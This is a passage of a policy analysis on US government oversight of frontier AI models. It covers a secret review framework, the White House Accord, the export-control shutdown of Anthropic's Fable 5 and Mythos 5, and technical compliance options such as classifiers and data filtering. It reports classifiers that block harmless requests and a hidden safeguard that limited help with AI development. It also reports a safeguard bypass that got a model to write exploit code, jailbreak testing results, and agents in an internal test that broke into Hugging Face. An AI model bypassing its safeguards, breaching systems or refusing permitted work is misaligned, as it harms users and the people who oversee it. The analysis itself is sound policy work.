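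The secrecy soon drew objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling", Forlini reports. US allies did not know whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Several senators wrote to the administration for information. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the groups argued that secrecy about how the government oversees such an important technology would reduce public trust in the government, and that Congress needed to see the framework while it was considering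 legislation.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By early December, there was still no sign that the framework had been published.

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but points to export controls as evidence that the government can publish a threshold without revealing its tests. For decades, officials have published figures such as the key length at which encryption products need a licence, while keeping their own assessment methods secret. A similar figure for AI would let a developer predict whether its model would face review. It would be harder to define than a key length because measurements of cyber capability depend on the test. Officials could still name the kinds of capability that matter and say how long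 a review can last.

### Does secrecy favour large firms?

The largest developers had more say. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios. Companies that were not invited to the August meeting still did not know what was in the final version. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies also have trouble deciding whether to volunteer when they have not seen the rules.

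However, the exclusion was not complete. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies attended on 4 August, and a White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented. The open-source side was also represented by Nvidia, a large company whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models.

The burden of review also falls mainly on the companies with the most advanced models. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably not be covered. Developers of open-weight models do not have to wait, but some of them told Nolan that exclusion could hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Their fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and the government has not publicly certified any model as safe under the framework.

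Secrecy seems most harmful to a company that is building a closed model near the frontier and was not briefed on the framework. The company may be covered without knowing it, and it cannot plan a launch around rules it has not read. For a small open-weight developer, the exemption probably matters more than the secrecy. Publishing the framework would help the unbriefed company with little harm to anyone else, but it would not change who gets early access to models unless the government also published its criteria for trusted partners.

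### The cost of waiting

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a model stays at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks, or 49 days. A 30-day review would last about 60 per cent as long as that. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was about 27 per cent as long, and a 90-day review would have lasted nearly twice as long as the typical lead.

These figures overstate the loss if competitors face the same review. Suppose one company finishes a model on day 0 and a rival finishes a better one on day 49. Without review, the first company leads for 49 days. If only the first company waits 30 days, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If both wait 30 days, the models come out on days 30 and 79, so customers get each one a month later, but the first company still leads for 49 days.

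How much review disadvantages a company depends on which competitors avoid it. A closed American model in review could fall behind open-weight models from China or the United States, which the framework excludes, or a model from an American competitor that declined to take part, since participation is voluntary. Companies therefore have a reason to want the rules to apply to everyone, even if they would prefer no review at all.

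The delay can also be shorter than the review. If the government tests a model while the developer is completing its own safety checks, the review delays release only by the days it continues after those checks end. The request for nearly finished models limits this overlap, but it also reduces the chance that officials will have to repeat tests after a late change. The 60 per cent figure is best read as a measure of lead time lost under one-sided review. It does not translate directly into lost revenue, because a developer still earns money from a model that has lost first place on an index.

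The 30 days come before partner access, so a bank or utility that hoped to use the model to find flaws in its own software may also have to wait. The delay matters less if the government uses the time to find serious flaws itself and passes them on.

### Is this licensing in fact?

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The administration sets standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may release its model to the public. He regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and thinks OpenAI had them in mind when, two weeks later, it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. Biden's order, he writes, contained only two main categories of regulation, for AI companies and cloud companies, and both were small by comparison.

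Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning, free-market think tank, also criticized the administration, telling Nolan that it was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Conner disagrees with Thierer about the remedy. He wants Congress to create a formal system that could include a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but his main concern is that a president could use such a power secretly to reward friends or punish critics.

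Officially, developers take part by choice. The licensing clause in the order supports this, as does OpenAI's description of what the government made as a request rather than a requirement. But OpenAI's statements also support Conner's position. The company had a launch planned for that day, changed it because officials asked, and openly regretted doing so. It probably would not have delayed the launch otherwise.

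No rule required OpenAI to get government clearance for GPT-5.6, so it could have refused the request without breaking a licensing law. But it could not know how the government would respond. Officials had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request almost as an order.

The phrase "de facto licensing" describes the pressure on the leading developers quite well, but it is too strong for the system as a whole. The public evidence consists largely of one delayed launch and one export-control order, which came within two weeks of each other and before the framework was finished. Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber without a publicly reported dispute over the launch date. A stronger test would be a leading developer declining a request and releasing its model on schedule. If the government then did nothing, the official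 account would be much more credible.

An informal system gives developers fewer procedural protections than licensing normally would. A licensing statute normally sets out what applicants must show and how they can appeal. A developer that receives an informal request may have no written decision to contest, and it is uncertain whether it could challenge the request in court. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight into a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. The bill had not become law by late November.

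### The White House Accord

The administration then moved away from government review. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and other executives attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not part of the Accord.

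The one-page document commits each signatory to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to prevent them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

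None of these layers lets the government examine a model before release. The companies choose their own auditors, and the Accord does not set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. But the Accord does cover training, so a company that kept its promises would watch for some dangers of internal deployment that a 30-day review near launch could miss. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal test.

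Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It does not replace the June order, which remains in force.

On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

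These dates make the Accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. They will learn less about how strict the audit is, because each company can meet the December deadline before the minimum standards are due. The federal task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force had 120 days from its creation on 4 October to write a report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Baker Botts adds that the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, which would put pressure on them whether or not they consented.

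## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use the model or Mythos 5, the version for selected partners. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everybody. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

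### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was meant for defensive work and had fewer safeguards against misuse for hacking. In the weeks before the launch, American and British officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

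Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then reported a narrower way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about the researchers' findings.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. It says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and calls the order a misunderstanding.

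Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's account of the text, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it exported either model to any country or gave it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The requirement would last "until further notice", and the company faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

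Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter for Reuters, writes that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both can be right, because the risk Freifeld describes closely follows the wording of the rule Lutnick cited, and neither report mentions supporting evidence in the letter.

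Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Either way, Anthropic would not have had time to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using them, so the shutdown went further than the order required. During the outage, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq, so it might be able to block only the users covered by a future order.

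### The return of access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter. He exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for receiving Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

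Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return first, apparently because officials knew who would be using it.

In a third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

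Published accounts of how long the episode lasted range from two to three weeks. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, as Spencer Fane and Cyber Security News report. Fable 5 was unavailable for about a day longer, from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds up to "roughly three" weeks. Bove (2026), writing in Fortune, gives two weeks, which is too short for Fable 5 but correct for the time between the first letter and the letter exempting Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places those letters one week apart, but the dates it gives are 14 days apart. Mondaq dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, but the model Anthropic announced that month was the earlier Mythos Preview.

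### What Anthropic changed and promised

The only technical change Anthropic has described is a new safety classifier, which it trained while "working closely with the government". By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that even when an attempt gets through, the answer might lack the detail an attacker needs. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in everyday coding and debugging.

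Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department had to act within hours. But strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness, and this account of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised to give government testers early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to work alongside them. It also promised to tell officials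 quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says these commitments partly reflect work it was already doing with the government.

Anthropic's promises extend well beyond the two models in the order. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Early access for testers is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic now risks another shutdown if the department decides that the company has broken a commitment. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for that decision.

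### Did pressure produce the change?

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a licence, and the published extracts contain no instruction for Anthropic to alter the model. The letter was therefore not formally a modification order, though it probably had the same effect.

While the models were unavailable, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that it could lift the controls (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic then trained a classifier against a technique it considered close to harmless. It had found that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic accepted more false alarms in order to block the technique, and the controls ended. It regularly updates its classifiers and might have done so anyway, but probably not while both of its best models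 were off the market.

The fix also suggests that the government was concerned about the safeguards rather than users' nationality. It was a classifier, which applies to American and foreign users alike. If foreign access had been the whole problem, a nationality check would have solved it, but Anthropic did not need one to make Fable 5 available again.

Officials and Anthropic were also applying different tests of danger. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes an incremental test, based on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a capability test, based only on whether the model has a sensitive skill. Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental test. The capability test is easier for an agency to apply, and Hoefer points out that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But the capability test could cover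 nearly every frontier model, and the government did not restrict the other models that Anthropic says could do the same things.

Much of the government's reasoning is still unknown. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He mentioned CAISI's role in assessing models but did not describe any results, according to S&P Global (2026).

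Concern about China may have contributed to the order. Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would fit the legal grounds in the letter better than a jailbreak does. However, Hoefer says a similar report, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Others suspected that the administration was singling out a company already in court with the Department of War. The published letters do not show whether the new classifier was a condition of the revocation or whether officials had any say in its design.

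### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

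BIS sets many export controls through a public list that describes each item, gives it a classification number and states which exports need a licence. It can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain exports immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to Mondaq. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

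Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS rule, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. Paragraph (b) of the rule lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military intelligence user, or be put to a military intelligence use, in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela.

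Neither ground fits the order well. The military intelligence rule lets the department quickly send a letter to one company, but it concerns particular countries, and a British bank or a Canadian law firm is not an obvious risk under it. The department could argue that hostile intelligence services hide behind customers in other countries, which would justify some controls beyond the listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record provides a factual basis for the department's concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or use.

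The power to set interim controls seems a better match for a new and dangerous technology. But the House members believe that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires the department to consult other agencies and notify the public first. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that applies to licences. His answer describes how BIS handles such letters in general, but does not explain why an interim control on an emerging technology could skip the steps the House members cite.

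### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds also depend on Anthropic having exported something. An export usually means sending or taking an item out of the United States, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person here is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, if a chip designer in California shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the company has exported them to Canada.

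*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it would be a considerable stretch to call remote use of Fable 5 a release of the model's technology. If a programmer in Toronto asks the model to correct a spreadsheet formula, the model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a line of text. She doesn't receive its weights, source code or design. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

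Earlier guidance on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have widely relied on. Mayer Brown interprets all three to mean that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from the bill that BIS did not already have this power. The bill alone is fairly weak evidence, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, but the three opinions strengthen it.

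The Harvard Law Review essay offers Anthropic another defence, an exception in the regulations for widely disseminated software. This defence is hard to combine with the main one, because if users never receive the model when they prompt it, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them, however many users there are.

### The best case for the government

The legal case for the order is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees. A foreign engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. But Rozenshtein points out that a rule limited to weights would not affect ordinary users and could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

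The government could argue that the controls cover customers because access lets them copy the model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

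The comparison is good but may understate the government's case, because Anthropic describes distillation as having already happened. Even so, the argument supports limits on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, and gives little reason to restrict the programmer in Toronto with her spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If the programmer in Toronto received instructions she needed to build such a tool, Anthropic might have exported technology to Canada. This theory avoids the dispute over release because the user plainly receives the answer.

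But hardly any answers are like that. Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and, according to Mayer Brown, he did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone build or use. The order also restricted answers that did not exist yet, which resembles the potential access that BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep the dangerous answers from getting out. The legal argument then depends on how serious the bypass was, which Anthropic and the government dispute.

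Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain. The essay is more convincing on ordinary use, which is most of what the order stopped. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued but dropped the case without a ruling after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

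### Sanctions law and other routes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) appears to be an easier basis in one respect. It covers a wide range of dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, so the government would not have to show that anything had been exported. IEEPA is the law behind many of the US sanctions administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services.

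But IEEPA, unlike the export-control statute, has a provision called the Berman Amendment that bars the president from using the law to control "informational materials". Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials. A court might disagree, but the argument has some force because Fable 5 mostly produces text.

The government would also have needed a declared emergency that covered the case. The Harvard Law Review essay considers Executive Order 13873, which declared one over threats to American information and communications technology. That order deals with technology coming into the United States and requires officials to decide whether particular countries or people are foreign adversaries. Using it to stop an American company from serving the whole world would reverse its purpose. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Commerce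 Department could not simply adopt the Treasury's broader approach to cloud services, because the two agencies act under different statutes.

Publicly listing the covered technology would have been a more regular use of export controls. The Biden administration had created a classification for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still define the capabilities that concern it and list them in a temporary category, 0Y521, so that every developer would know which models were covered. Listing a model would not by itself make prompting it an export. The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap directly, but it was still pending in Congress when the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

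## What a required technical change consists of

Anthropic spent about two weeks on the classifier that allowed Fable 5 back on the market, and did not change the model's weights. An authority could also ask a developer to change what a model has learned, which tools it can use, who may use it or how the company secures the weights. Controls around a model are usually the quickest to change. Changes to training data take longest because the developer has to retrain the model.

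The times in the table are rough estimates for a large developer that already has the staff and software it needs.

| What changes | Time needed | Main cost | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | A new training run | Records of what the filter removed; tests of the new model's knowledge |
| Weights | Days to weeks | Damage to other skills or safeguards | Tests of the version customers use, repeated after later updates |
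| Input and output classifiers | Days to weeks | Computing power; harmless requests blocked | Attempts by expert testers; refusal rates on real traffic |
| Tools and permissions | Hours to days | Less useful agents | Current settings; live attempts to use a blocked tool |
| User verification and tiered access | Days for a short list, months for the public | Privacy; lost customers | Checks on a sample of accounts |
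| Monitoring | Days to weeks | Staff; privacy | Logs; response times to planted test cases |
| Security of the weights | Weeks to months | Slower research; new equipment | Inspections; simulated break-ins |
| Throttling or shutdown | Minutes to hours | Lost service | Outside attempts to use the model |

### Training data

Developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on weapons-related biology by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. A keyword search cleared about 92 per cent of documents. In the strictest version the team discarded the rest, and in a milder one they used a small classifier to recheck some of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

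The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no apparent loss of other skills. They also resisted learning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use hazardous information from a prompt or a search tool. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

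Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, cut a model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents may work better. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better on larger models, which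 is encouraging, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

An order to filter training data takes far less compute to follow before training than afterwards. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also rises with the size of the model. For the 1-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would use less than 0.01 per cent of the training compute. If the order came after training, the company would have to repeat its 100-day run.

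Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has filtered its data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from an open-weight model's training data. But Stella Biderman, of the *Deep Ignorance* team, told Fortune (2025) that large companies reveal little about their training data because of competition and copyright risks. An authority would probably need confidential access to the filter and to samples of what it removed.

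### The weights

A developer can also train a finished model further, for instance on examples of good refusals. This takes far less computing power than the original training but usually leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove that knowledge by adjusting the weights.

Unlearning often removes knowledge only temporarily. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which unlearned knowledge returned after later training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods fail when a developer compresses the model to 4 bits per weight to make it cheaper to run. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score immediately after unlearning may mean only that the knowledge is harder to bring out.

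One good test result is weak evidence that a developer has complied with an order to remove a capability. The authority should ask for new tests after each round of training, and for tests of the compressed version of the model if customers use it. Any knowledge left hidden in the model matters less when the developer keeps the weights private, because the developer can then control further training and put a classifier in front of the model.

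### Classifiers

In Anthropic's system, the developer writes rules about what the model may help with, uses a language model to generate many examples that follow or break them, and trains a classifier on the examples. The rules might allow help with chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the system cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

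*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The second figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing power. A very small classifier, called a probe, reads the numbers that the model already computes while it writes an answer. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier reads both the request and the answer. The team ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of it to the larger classifier.

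The team paid people to look for flaws in four designs. The team counted a flaw as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
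| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the clearest result. Anthropic says the newest design adds only about 1 per cent to the computing power needed to run a model. It also claims an 87 per cent fall in refusals, measured against the 0.38 figure from 2025. Refusals were about a third lower than in the previous generation in the table, but slightly higher than in the two-stage design without a probe.

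The evidence that the newest design is safer is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about four flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. At the rate for two stages without a probe, they would have found about two, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that the paid participants had missed. An authority that relies on such tests needs to know who did the testing as well as how many attempts they made.

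### What a small error rate means at scale

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmful requests and 500 million harmless ones in a month. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests blocks 9,900 and misses 100. If it also blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, that adds 500,000 blocks, so only about 2 per cent of its 509,900 blocks are correct.

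If the classifier blocked half as many harmless requests, the share of its blocks that are correct would rise to only about 4 per cent. For that share to reach half, it could block no more than about one harmless request in 50,000.

Suppose officials demand that the classifier catch 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer meets this target with a stricter setting that doubles the wrongful blocks. The classifier then stops 90 more harmful requests and 500,000 more harmless ones, or about 5,600 harmless for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if answers to the 90 requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is much harder to justify if a weaker model would have given the same answers.

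The harm to users also depends on what happens after a block. A blocked Fable 5 request goes to an older model, so the user can still get an answer. If an authority instead ordered Anthropic to suspend everyone whose request set off a classifier like the one in this example, most of the suspended users would probably be innocent.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only low-risk answers. It calls this a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch, and the company has since adjusted it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests.

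A tight deadline can also lead to a worse safeguard. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models. After complaints, the company agreed to show users when it was limiting their help. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. An authority that wants a fix within days should ask whether users will be able to see the fix.

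### Controls on access and use

Many models can browse the web, run code or operate other software. A developer can remove a tool, confine it to an isolated computer or require a person to approve certain actions. These changes often require only new settings, but they make the model less useful for long tasks. Restricting search can support data filtering, since a model may otherwise find online the information that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person with the same search tool could find that information without the model.

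Tiered access gives vetted users more than the public gets. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. Vetting keeps some of the benefit that a general ban would lose. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview. But vetting a hundred organisations is much easier than checking millions of users, and an identity check cannot show a person's intentions.

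Monitoring means looking for patterns across many conversations, such as one account repeatedly asking for parts of the same dangerous procedure. It can catch misuse that no single request reveals, but often only after the user has received some answers. It also requires someone to keep the conversations, which many business customers do not want the developer to do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that would keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. An order to keep logs should therefore state who holds them and for how long.

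Securing a model's weights means encrypting them, limiting which staff and machines can reach them, and restricting how much data can leave those machines. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the machines that hold it can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 100 days to copy it over that connection, which gives staff time to notice. The restrictions may inconvenience researchers, who also need to move models between machines.

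A developer can also limit the number of requests per user, block access in certain places or switch a model off. In June, Anthropic took both of its models offline within hours. An outsider can easily confirm that a public service has stopped, but not that the company has stopped using the model internally.

### Naming a result or a means

An order can require a result, such as keeping successful misuse below a set rate, or a means, such as installing a particular filter. For classifiers and training methods, requiring a result is usually better because the methods change quickly. If an authority had required Anthropic's first classifiers in early 2025, the company might still have had to use them a year later, when it had a design that needed much less compute and knew of weaknesses in the old one.

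Officials could also choose the wrong method. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers for filtering training data, and the one based on a large language model scored best on sample documents. But when they added it as a second step in the real filter, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. An official who chose that classifier for its score on the samples would have made the filter slightly less effective.

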